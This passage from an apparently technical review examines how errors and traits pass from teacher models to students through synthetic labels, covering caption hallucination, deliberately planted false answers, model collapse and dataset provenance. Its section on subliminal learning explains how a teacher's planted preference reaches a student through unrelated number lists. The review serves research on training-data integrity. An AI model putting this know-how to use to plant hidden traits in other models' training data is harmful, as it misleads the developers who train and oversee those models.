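The term $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S)$ measures how far the teacher's labels depart from the right answers, and it stays the same however many labels the teacher produces. More data can reduce the other term, which measures how far the student is from matching the teacher. The equation holds exactly only if students match the teacher on average, but it explains the results well. Students trained on synthetic labels stopped improving earlier than students trained on human ones. When the task was to sort product descriptions into categories, students reached 66.1% accuracy with labels from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 92.7% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 96.3% for human labels.

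Much of the accuracy lost on statements from political manifestos came from labels on which the teacher was inconsistent, rather than from systematic errors. Training on the larger teacher's labels gave 71.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for human labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* reports that accuracy rose to 81.6% when people relabelled only the statements for which the teacher's answer changed with the examples in its prompt. Varying the examples can't reveal an error that the teacher makes every time.

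Detecting a consistent error requires some correct labels for the same kind of case. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) proves that where real data are missing, one can't distinguish a real pattern from a systematic error using synthetic labels alone. For example, if the teacher model has labelled every picture of a moth and no entomologist has labelled any, nothing in the dataset shows whether the moth has the spots that the labels describe.

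### How errors add up in a caption

A caption counts as hallucination-free only if all of its claims are correct. If each of $n$ claims is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, the hallucination-free rate is $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 5% per claim, only $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of captions with eight claims are hallucination-free, and only 44% of those with sixteen.

Zhang and colleagues at Tencent measured both error rates in samples of 1,000 captions. The datasets include their own Hunyuan-Recap100M, which has 100 million captions, and Recap-DataComp-1B, which has captions of about a billion web images. The fourth column below shows the result of applying the formula to the average number of details per caption.

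| Captions | Details per caption | False details (%) | Clean captions if errors were independent (%) | Clean captions measured (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CapsFusion | 2.6 | 14.0 | 68 | 72.3 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9 | 14 | 29.7 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2 | 71 | 77.9 |

The measured rates are all higher than the formula predicts, which suggests that false details tend to occur together in the same captions. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) found two patterns that could cause this clustering. Most captioning models made more errors on illustrations and images with text than on buildings and scenery, and fewer errors in the opening sentence than in the next three.

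The hallucination-free rate also makes short captions look more accurate than they are. One in seven details in CapsFusion's captions is false, but 72.3% of the captions have no false details because they contain so few details overall. When Zhang and colleagues' model captioned the same images, the rate was only slightly higher, at 73.9%, even though only about one detail in eighteen was false, because its captions had 6.9 details on average.

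### Hunyuan-Recap

Zhang and colleagues built their captioning model by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on captions written by GPT-4o. They prompted GPT-4o to describe each image in more than 50 words without subjective comments such as "gives a sense of tranquility", then add names from the image's title if the image supported them, and finally explain what it had changed. The captions still contained many hallucinations, so people reviewed them and kept about 43,000 for the fine-tuning.

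Zhang and colleagues then used preference training. The model wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. Two other models, each with 72 billion parameters, split every caption into details and checked them, which gave a best and a worst caption for each image. Longer captions usually have more errors, so the model might have learned just to write less. To prevent this, the researchers kept a selection of pairs in which the better captions were, on average, about as long as the worse ones.

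The method was DPO, in which the weight of each pair changes during training. For an image $I$ and a caption $y$, let

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I)},$$

which measures how much training has raised the probability $\pi_\theta$ of a caption above its probability under a frozen reference model, scaled by a constant $\beta$. The weight of each pair in an update is $\sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$, where $y_w$ is the better caption, $y_l$ the worse one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to prefer the better caption, so old pairs have less and less influence.

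Progress levelled off after 218,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues then made the improved model the new reference and had it write new captions, which produced another 139,000 pairs containing the errors it still made. On a held-out test set judged by GPT-4o, the hallucination-free rate rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen2-VL to 77.9% for the final model.

One experiment tested whether cleaner labels make a better student by training the same kind of model on 20 million captions from each of four sources. GPT-4o judged the captions that the students wrote for 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the scores on 14 other tests, on subjects such as charts, documents and science questions.

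| Training captions | Clean labels (%) | Clean student captions (%) | Clean student captions after fine-tuning (%) | Average of 14 other tests, before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web alt text | not measured | 68.4 | 39.3 | 52.1 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 53.4 |
| Original Qwen2-VL | 48.3, on other images | 65.1 | 66.2 | 57.8 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 77.9 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 58.3 |

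The students trained on Recap-DataComp-1B and Hunyuan-Recap100M were about as reliable as their labels. Fine-tuning both students on the same data narrowed the gap between them from 40 points to 28. So the original labels still affected the students' captions, which is strong evidence that developers can't rely on fine-tuning to correct errors learned from them.

These two students trained on different images, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of this size. The test images came from DataComp, the same source as the images in Recap-DataComp-1B, so they should have favoured the student that did worse. The choice of GPT-4o as judge is a bigger concern because it also wrote the first captions for the Hunyuan model. A bias towards text from related models could explain part of the nine-point lead over the student trained on Qwen2-VL's captions, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

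The alt-text student's result is a reason to interpret this measure with caution. Its rate of 68.4% probably reflects short captions in the style of alt text. The rate fell to 39.3% after fine-tuning, presumably on longer answers.

Cleaner labels improved scores on the other tests much less. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 59.35 for the Hunyuan student and 58.31 for the student trained on the original Qwen2-VL's captions, but these averages include the hallucination-free rate. Without it, the gain falls from about one point to half a point, and the student with the less accurate labels did better on five of the 14 tests. Even the captions in Recap-DataComp-1B, 70% of which contain a hallucination, gave slightly better results on these tests than alt text did.

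A separate recognition test had about 60 images in each of 20 categories. The Hunyuan student averaged 43.8, the Qwen2-VL student 40.0 and the alt-text student 36.3. On art, the Hunyuan student led the Qwen2-VL student only narrowly (37.8 to 36.3), and on medical images it scored 34.0, below the alt-text student's 41.3. With so few images per category, the differences on art and medical images could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that better general captions are enough for specialised subjects.

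### Deliberately false answers

Zhang and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ in more than their errors. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors by adding them deliberately. They took 100,000 training examples for LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4o replace some of the answers with false ones that had to look plausible to someone who couldn't see the image. For example, GPT-4o changed a lobster sandwich to a turkey sandwich and a wooden table to a marble countertop.

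The table gives average scores over 11 tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 correct examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 false examples | 39.1 |
| The same, with 1.4% of the weights disabled afterwards | 57.1 |

Leaving out 60,000 examples lowered the score by 2.4 points, while replacing them with false ones lowered it by 22.6. The false answers therefore did harm beyond the loss of the correct ones they replaced.

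Gou and colleagues called the damage superficial because of the partial recovery in the last row. They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then disabled weights that were important for false answers but not for correct ones. Disabling a few weights could not have restored a lost ability to interpret images, so the student seems to have kept most of that ability and also learned to give wrong answers.

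What the student model learned also depended on the format of the question. When Gou and colleagues left one format uncorrupted, such as short answer or multiple choice, the student did about as well in that format as a student trained only on correct data, even though most of its other training answers were false.

The damage also varied by test. With half of the answers false, the score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, fell from 84.3 to 62.9, while the score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 75.5 to 74.0. The majority condition may explain part of this difference. A false answer to a yes-or-no question is always the opposite of the correct one, so right and wrong answers are about equally common in the training data. With four options, the false answers can be spread over three letters, so the correct letter stays the most common. The majority condition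 can't be the whole explanation, because the score on OKVQA, where the student answers in its own words, also fell, from 52.3 to 38.7.

### Repairing the student

Disabling weights is useful mainly for diagnosis. To choose which weights to disable, Gou and colleagues needed examples they knew to be correct, examples they knew to be false, and a second model trained only on correct data. A developer who had all of these could use the second model instead.

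Further training on correct examples is more practical. As few as 20,000 examples improved every damaged model, and with more, the scores soon approached those of a model never trained on false answers.

The developer still has to find the correct examples. Gou and colleagues had the damaged student find them, a method they call self-validation. They gave it each image, question and answer from its training data and asked whether the answer was correct. They then used the examples it was most confident were correct for the repair. When half of the answers in a dataset were false, this method could select a quarter of the correct examples with more than 90% precision. Ranking examples by how easily the student predicts the answer (its perplexity) gave less than 70% precision, because training on false answers makes them easier to predict too.

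Students trained on some false answers were better at this than a student trained only on correct ones. If $z = 0$ means that an answer is false and $z = 1$ that it is correct, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(z = 1 \mid x, y) = 1 - p(z = 0)\,\frac{p(y \mid x, z = 0)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

for an image and question $x$ and an answer $y$. To judge an answer, the student needs some idea of how likely it would be if someone were answering falsely, and false training examples provide that. With only 10% of the answers false, the student already assigned much higher probabilities to planted answers when asked for an incorrect one.

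When half of the answers were false, the full procedure raised the average score from 49.1 to 60.2, close to the undamaged model's 61.7. It worked for language models with at least 3 billion parameters but failed for one with half a billion, which did not distinguish correct answers from false ones well enough.

### Planted errors and a teacher's own

The repair depends on the student disagreeing with the false labels. This is likely for planted errors, because a student that can recognise a lobster sandwich will probably disagree with a label that calls it turkey. GPT-4o wrote all the false answers from the same instructions, so they may also share patterns that make them easy to detect. A teacher's own mistakes are harder to repair, because a student with similar training may make them too. *From Denoising to Refining* (2025), which trains a model to correct planted errors in captions,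 acknowledges that such errors may not match the mistakes the model typically makes.

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) looks for those characteristic mistakes. Its system splits captions into sentences, groups sentences with similar meanings and uses a vision-language model to check them against the images. It then takes the group with the most errors, sorts its images by how well they match, and finds what the worst-matching images have in common.

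In a sample of 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V, which developers often use for training, the system found that captions were 17.2 times as likely to mention a nonexistent white tablecloth when the image contained a table. Captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B were 3.1 times as likely to mention a nonexistent handbag when the image contained a bus. The tablecloth figure is less striking than it sounds, because hardly any caption would mention a tablecloth in a picture without a table. It also doesn't measure how often captions of images with tables include a false tablecloth. Still, self-validation might miss this kind of error, because a student model that also associates tables with tablecloths may well confirm the label.

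*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found that six vision-language models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones in chest X-rays. A student model trained on reports by such a model would learn the same bias, and adding more X-rays labeled the same way would not correct it. The errors would also be hard to find. In a test with errors planted in chest X-ray reports, Varma and colleagues' system identified the visual feature linked to the error in only 36.7% of datasets, even with five guesses.

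Varma and colleagues consider it likely that students learn these false associations, but they didn't train any. A related task gives a better indication that planted and natural errors differ. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Munakata and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the false words in a caption. For one training set, people marked the errors two video models had made. For the other, Llama 3.3 inserted errors into captions that matched their videos well.

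Training on 500 examples of natural errors marked by people gave an $F_{0.5}$ score of 55.6, compared with 42.5 for 500 examples of planted errors. $F_{0.5}$ is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall. With about 5,000 planted examples, the score passed 55.8, so it took roughly ten planted errors to replace one natural error.

Nakada and colleagues take this to mean that large synthetic sets can outperform human annotation, but they compared 5,000 synthetic examples with only 500 human ones. The human-marked training set also had an advantage because the test captions came from the same two video models and the same annotation project, so some of the gap may come from the choice of videos instead of the errors. The task is to find false words, not to write captions, so the ten-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much either kind of error harms a student model that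 describes images.

### Accurate captions that cause hallucinations

A student can also learn to hallucinate from captions that are true. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, suspected that long, detailed captions force small models to predict things they can't make out. If a label mentions three limousines but the student's image encoder can't tell them apart, the student can only guess the number, much as it would guess a leaked fact, even though the number is visible in the picture.

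Their method, KnowAda, adapts the captions to a particular student. A language model turns each caption into questions, such as how many limousines there are. The student answers each question several times from the image, and a language model compares the answers with the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

$$d = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}.$$

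If $d$ is above a threshold, Gemini rewrites the caption without that detail. In one example, the student recognised a monorail in six of ten attempts ($d = 0.4$) and counted the limousines correctly in four ($d = 0.6$). A threshold of 0.5 would keep the monorail and remove the number of limousines. In the published rewrite, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles" and the Sahara hotel becomes "a hotel".

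For their main experiments, Yanuka and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.2. They rewrote long, human-written captions from the image dataset DOCCI and a second set of captions that Gemini had written for the same images. For LLaVA-7B, the rewriting shortened the human captions from an average of 122 words to about 81, and Gemini's from 92 to about 64. People then checked the claims in the students' own captions against the images. In the table, coverage is the share of facts in the reference description that the student's caption included.

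| LLaVA-7B trained on | False claims (%) | Coverage (%) | Words per student caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human captions | 33.4 | 48.1 | 109 |
| Human captions, rewritten | 17.1 | 31.8 | 55 |
| Gemini captions | 19.3 | 65.3 | 79 |
| Gemini captions, rewritten | 15.8 | 47.4 | 54 |

Rewriting the human captions halved the share of false claims but also reduced coverage by a third. For Gemini's captions, the student's share of false claims fell by 3.5 points and its coverage fell by more than a quarter. The drop in false claims could be chance, since people checked only 20 images per model, with about 175 claims.

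The student trained on human captions also made far more false claims than the one trained on Gemini's, even though Yanuka and colleagues consider the human captions more reliable. Label accuracy alone can't explain this difference. The human captions may have described more things that a small model can't detect, or the student may have learned from them to write more.

A control experiment suggests that length is the main cause. Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random, instead of removing the ones the student had got wrong, as KnowAda does. By an automatic measure, 47.2% of the student's claims were false after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after KnowAda. Random removal therefore achieved over 90% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from having fewer details of any kind. KnowAda did preserve slightly more coverage than random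 removal, at 25.8% compared with 23.9%. Length also matters for chest X-rays. Wang and Li could predict which answers contained hallucinations from length alone, with an AUC of up to 0.908.

But length can't be the only cause. *ReflectCAP* (2026) fine-tuned two newer models, InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 9,647 of the human DOCCI captions, and the models' accuracy fell substantially. When fine-tuned instead on model-written captions of the same images, the models kept their accuracy and covered more of each image. If any increase in detail caused hallucinations, accuracy should have fallen in this case too.

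*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same problem with a strong teacher. The teacher, Qwen3-VL, scores 88.9 on POPE, and the original LLaVA student scores 85.9. Training LLaVA on data from Qwen3-VL lowered LLaVA's score, and more data lowered it further. For this student, true labels acted like a systematic error. The proposed explanation is that the student can't find the labeled details in its visual input, so it learns to guess them from what usually appears in such scenes.

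The choice of teacher depends partly on the resolution at which the student receives images. A larger teacher may correctly describe the veins on a beetle's wing, but the description helps only if the student's image is sharp enough to show them. If it isn't, a developer can delete the veins from the labels, but one who needs a model that can describe beetle wings would do better to give the student a sharper image or a better encoder.

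### Why the measured damage differs

False answers in the training data lowered the scores of Gou and colleagues' student by more than 20 points on standard tests, while much cleaner captions raised the scores of Zhang and colleagues' student by half a point on such tests. One reason for the difference is that Gou and colleagues planted false answers in the same formats that their tests use. Keeping a format clean protected the scores in that format. By the same logic, hallucinated captions should mainly affect how a student writes captions, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the large difference.

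A test question also specifies what the student should look for. A student asked to read the third bar of a chart doesn't have to choose which objects to mention, but one asked to describe an image does, and it can add objects that are common in such scenes but absent from the image. Benchmark averages can therefore miss much of the damage to descriptions. Some damage does show up in tests. BioCAP's plain captions made students worse at naming species, although the missing species names may have contributed.

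The errors also entered training at different stages. Gou and colleagues' false answers were in the student's last stage of training, while Zhang and colleagues' captions came early, so fine-tuning could have corrected some of their effects. A dataset with 60% deliberately false answers is also far worse than a careful developer would use. Even with subtler defects, planted in 300,000 examples, *Evian* (2026) found that sound logic in the training answers mattered more for the student than rich detail.

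Natural errors clearly affect descriptions. MiniGPT-4 mentioned far fewer nonexistent objects when it was trained on LLaVA's labels after HalluciDoctor had corrected them. But that experiment changed random and systematic errors together, so we can't tell from it which kind did the harm. The false tablecloths in ShareGPT4V's captions would allow a cleaner test. A developer could train one student on the original captions, a second on the captions with the false tablecloths deleted, and a third on captions with the same number of false objects scattered at random. The developer could then count the tablecloths each student invents for pictures of bare tables.

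## When labels come from models trained on earlier synthetic labels

A model trained on synthetic labels can then label another dataset. Its errors may reach developers who have never seen the original labels and don't know a language model wrote them.

### From PaintingForm to MMArt

Wang and colleagues used GalleryGPT to write the formal analyses in MMArt. GalleryGPT was trained on PaintingForm, whose texts GPT-4 and Gemini wrote from titles and painters' names. Wang and colleagues justify the choice partly by saying that GalleryGPT was trained on "expert-annotated PaintingForm data", but Bin and colleagues state that language models wrote the PaintingForm texts.

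Readers can easily make the mistake of thinking that experts wrote PaintingForm, because Bin and colleagues often call its texts "annotations", a word that many associate with human work. Someone who believes this has little reason to check the texts for objects that aren't in the paintings. Synthetic text was also used at an earlier stage, since GalleryGPT's base model, ShareGPT4V-7B, had already been trained on captions by GPT-4V.

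The judge model gave the formal texts the lowest scores in MMArt, including 3.62 out of 5 for accuracy. The scores are consistent with GalleryGPT having inherited errors from PaintingForm, but they could also be low because GalleryGPT is a small, older model that receives each painting at 336 by 336 pixels. On a canvas one metre wide, each pixel covers about three millimetres, so much of the brushwork is lost. Human annotators preferred GalleryGPT's analyses to Claude's, but those analyses could still contain inherited errors.

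A fairer test would give ShareGPT4V-7B the same paintings and prompt, then compare its accuracy with GalleryGPT's. Researchers could also trace errors through paintings that appear in both datasets. If GPT-4 described a window that isn't in the painting and GalleryGPT later described the same window, GalleryGPT probably learned the error from GPT-4's text. GalleryGPT trained for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about four passes through its training texts, so it may have memorised some of them.

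### Model collapse

When models train on model output over several generations, their output can get worse each time. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, credit Shumailov and colleagues with naming this problem "model collapse". Rare cases usually disappear first. If a finding appears in one report in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that favours its most probable sentences will lose it faster.

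Suppose a model mentions a rare finding only a fraction $c$ as often as its training reports do. Let $p_0$ be the finding's share in real reports, $q_t$ its share in the training data of generation $t$, and $\lambda$ the proportion of real reports that the developer keeps in each new training set. Then

$$q_{t+1} = \lambda p_0 + (1-\lambda)\,c\,q_t.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and no real reports, the share falls to 6% of its original value after four generations. If a quarter of the reports are real, it levels off at 40% of its original value, because the real reports keep reintroducing the finding. Adding more synthetic reports doesn't change $c$, so it can't prevent the decline.

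He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of R2GenGPT, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Each generation received the same 9,781 real X-rays but trained on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94, and the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%. The average length stayed at about 68 words, so a length filter would not have caught the problem.

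The reports also became more dangerous. The rate of false reassurance, where a report mentions no acute findings although the patient has a critical one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so most of the added harm came from omissions. The figures that He and colleagues give for collapsed lungs contradict each other, which makes their results for individual findings less reliable than their evidence for the loss of variety. But using real images clearly didn't prevent model collapse.

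The remedies were tested on a text-only report generator, not on R2GenGPT. Mixing in real reports slowed the decline, but adding more synthetic reports did not stop it. With 25% real reports, filtering the synthetic ones for quality left a vocabulary of 93 words, compared with 43 for random selection. Both are far below the 3,611 words at the start of the run without real reports.

Vocabulary can grow while the text gets worse in other ways. When He and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled, but terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. Vocabulary also grew when Hu and colleagues trained BLIP-2, an older captioning model, on its own captions of 1,000 COCO photographs for ten generations. The captions became more varied but less grammatical. Their similarity to the photographs, as measured by CLIP, peaked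 at generation 3, and their CIDEr score peaked at generation 5.

Hu and colleagues suggest that varied images make the captions more varied, but that can't be the whole explanation, because R2GenGPT also received real images. Chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs, though, and many have nearly the same correct report, so a stock paragraph may be a safer guess for an X-ray.

The table shows how closely the captions matched human ones after ten generations, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1.

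| Training data in each generation | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| BLIP-2's latest captions | 0.017 |
| Captions by the original BLIP-2 only | 0.039 |
| BLIP-2's latest captions, with new pictures from a frozen image generator | 0.032 |
| The same, but the image generator also trains on synthetic data | 0.009 |
| BLIP-2's latest captions mixed with captions by a second, frozen captioner | 0.071 |

A frozen model seems to help because it can't drift along with the model being trained. The evidence is limited, since the difference between 0.017 and 0.032 is within the reported variation. BLEU scores also drop when captions differ in style, and BLIP-2's captions were much longer than the human ones from the start.

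### Captioners that relabel their own training images

A model can also improve for a while by rewriting its own training data. In *VILA²*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model, had it write new captions for its pretraining images, and retrained from scratch on the recaptioned data. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, accuracy was 61.6% with the original web captions. It rose to 62.5%, 63.5% and 63.7% over the first three rounds, then fell to 63.6% in the fourth.

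The improvement probably came from a smaller, better dataset that Fang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned model recaptioned the pretraining images, it transferred some of what it had learned from that dataset to a much larger one. There was little left to transfer in further rounds. After the gains stopped, the team fine-tuned specialist captioners on extra data about spatial relations, object positions and text in images, and the specialists' captions improved the model further.

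Keeping the original web text also helped. After one round of relabelling, the model trained on both the web text and the new captions scored 85.0 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. The model trained on only the new captions scored 81.0, below the 84.2 reached before any relabelling.

Test scores can improve without every caption becoming more accurate. One web caption reads "Boris Johnson riding on the street." The published rewrites drop the name and describe the cyclist's jacket as blue in the first round, grey in the second and black in the third, so at least two of the colours must be wrong. Yet GPT-4V and Gemini generally gave higher scores to captions from later rounds.

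### Subliminal learning

A student model can also acquire a trait from its teacher through training text that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and use software to discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model trains on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, but afterwards it often names the cat as its favourite animal.

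Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why a shared base model matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and acquiring the preference moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is a direction of length one. If training on the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by $\delta$, the squared distance between the two models changes by

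$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top d.$$

A small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever $\delta$ points partly along $d$. The numbers don't have to be about cats, because learning to reproduce them can require some of the same parameter changes. The same changes generally have different effects in a model with different starting parameters.

A shared base isn't strictly necessary, but transfer is much weaker without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia language models. When teacher and student started from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 points in those runs. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Beyond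 Owls* (2026) found a similar limit for a skill, counting letters. Training on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised the score of a student with the same base by 16.8 points, but a student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The training method also strongly affects how much of the teacher's preference the student picks up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after rank-1 LoRA. Training on more unique examples also strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning with full fine-tuning too, although Nief and colleagues had concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

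The effect can depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Not all preferences transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a preference for raccoons did not, and that adding the teacher's preference directly to the model's internal activations didn't induce it either.

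Hatami and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning with images in November 2026. They trained one teacher to prefer pictures of a particular animal and a control teacher to have no such preference. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in unrelated images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Hatami and colleagues kept only correct replies and trained a student on each teacher's numbers.

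When asked to choose among pictures of six animals, the student whose teacher preferred pandas chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. This was the largest effect across 48 combinations of model, animal and method of generating the numbers. Preferences for facial features such as beards transferred weakly, if at all. Every student was trained with LoRA and had the same base model as its teacher, so the experiments don't show whether preferences transfer between different vision-language models.

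Training a student without images can still affect how it processes pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students only on number lists. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favoured subject. In the cases they tested, the shift was similar when the teacher's prompt told it to hate the subject, so the student seems to acquire the topic more than the attitude towards it.

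Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for errors in GalleryGPT, which doesn't share a base with GPT-4 or Gemini. A student built on Qwen3-VL-8B would share a base with the model that wrote MMArt's narrative texts. But if the teacher is the student's starting model, $\varepsilon$ is zero, apart from any effect of the prompt, and there is no hidden difference to transfer. A teacher fine-tuned from the same base poses a greater risk. These experiments used deliberately planted traits, so they don't show how often ordinary captions transmit a teacher's natural biases.

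### What a dataset should record

Developers can't rule out a subliminal trait by reading the labels, so they need to know which model wrote the labels and how that model was trained. The table shows how they could record this for one of MMArt's formal analyses.

| What to record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher and base model | GalleryGPT, built on ShareGPT4V-7B |
| Source of the teacher's training labels | PaintingForm, written by GPT-4 and Gemini from titles and painters' names |
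| Inputs | The painting at 336 by 336 pixels, and a list of any metadata supplied with it |
| Prompt and settings | Full text of the formal prompt, default temperature, at most 256 tokens |
| Later changes | Text over 150 words trimmed at the end of a sentence |
| Checks | Filters for language, length and duplicates; judge scores for 300 paintings; human comparisons for 25 |

The second row would have prevented the confusion about PaintingForm. A full record would also include each model's exact version and the date of generation, because a name like "GPT-4" covers several versions.

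The record should accompany each label, not just the dataset as a whole. Developers need to know which labels people wrote to keep a fixed share of human-written text in later training sets. When a model combines several texts, as in MMArt's merged captions, the combined text needs the records of all of them. For each check, the record should also include the result and what the checker consulted, such as the picture or a catalogue.
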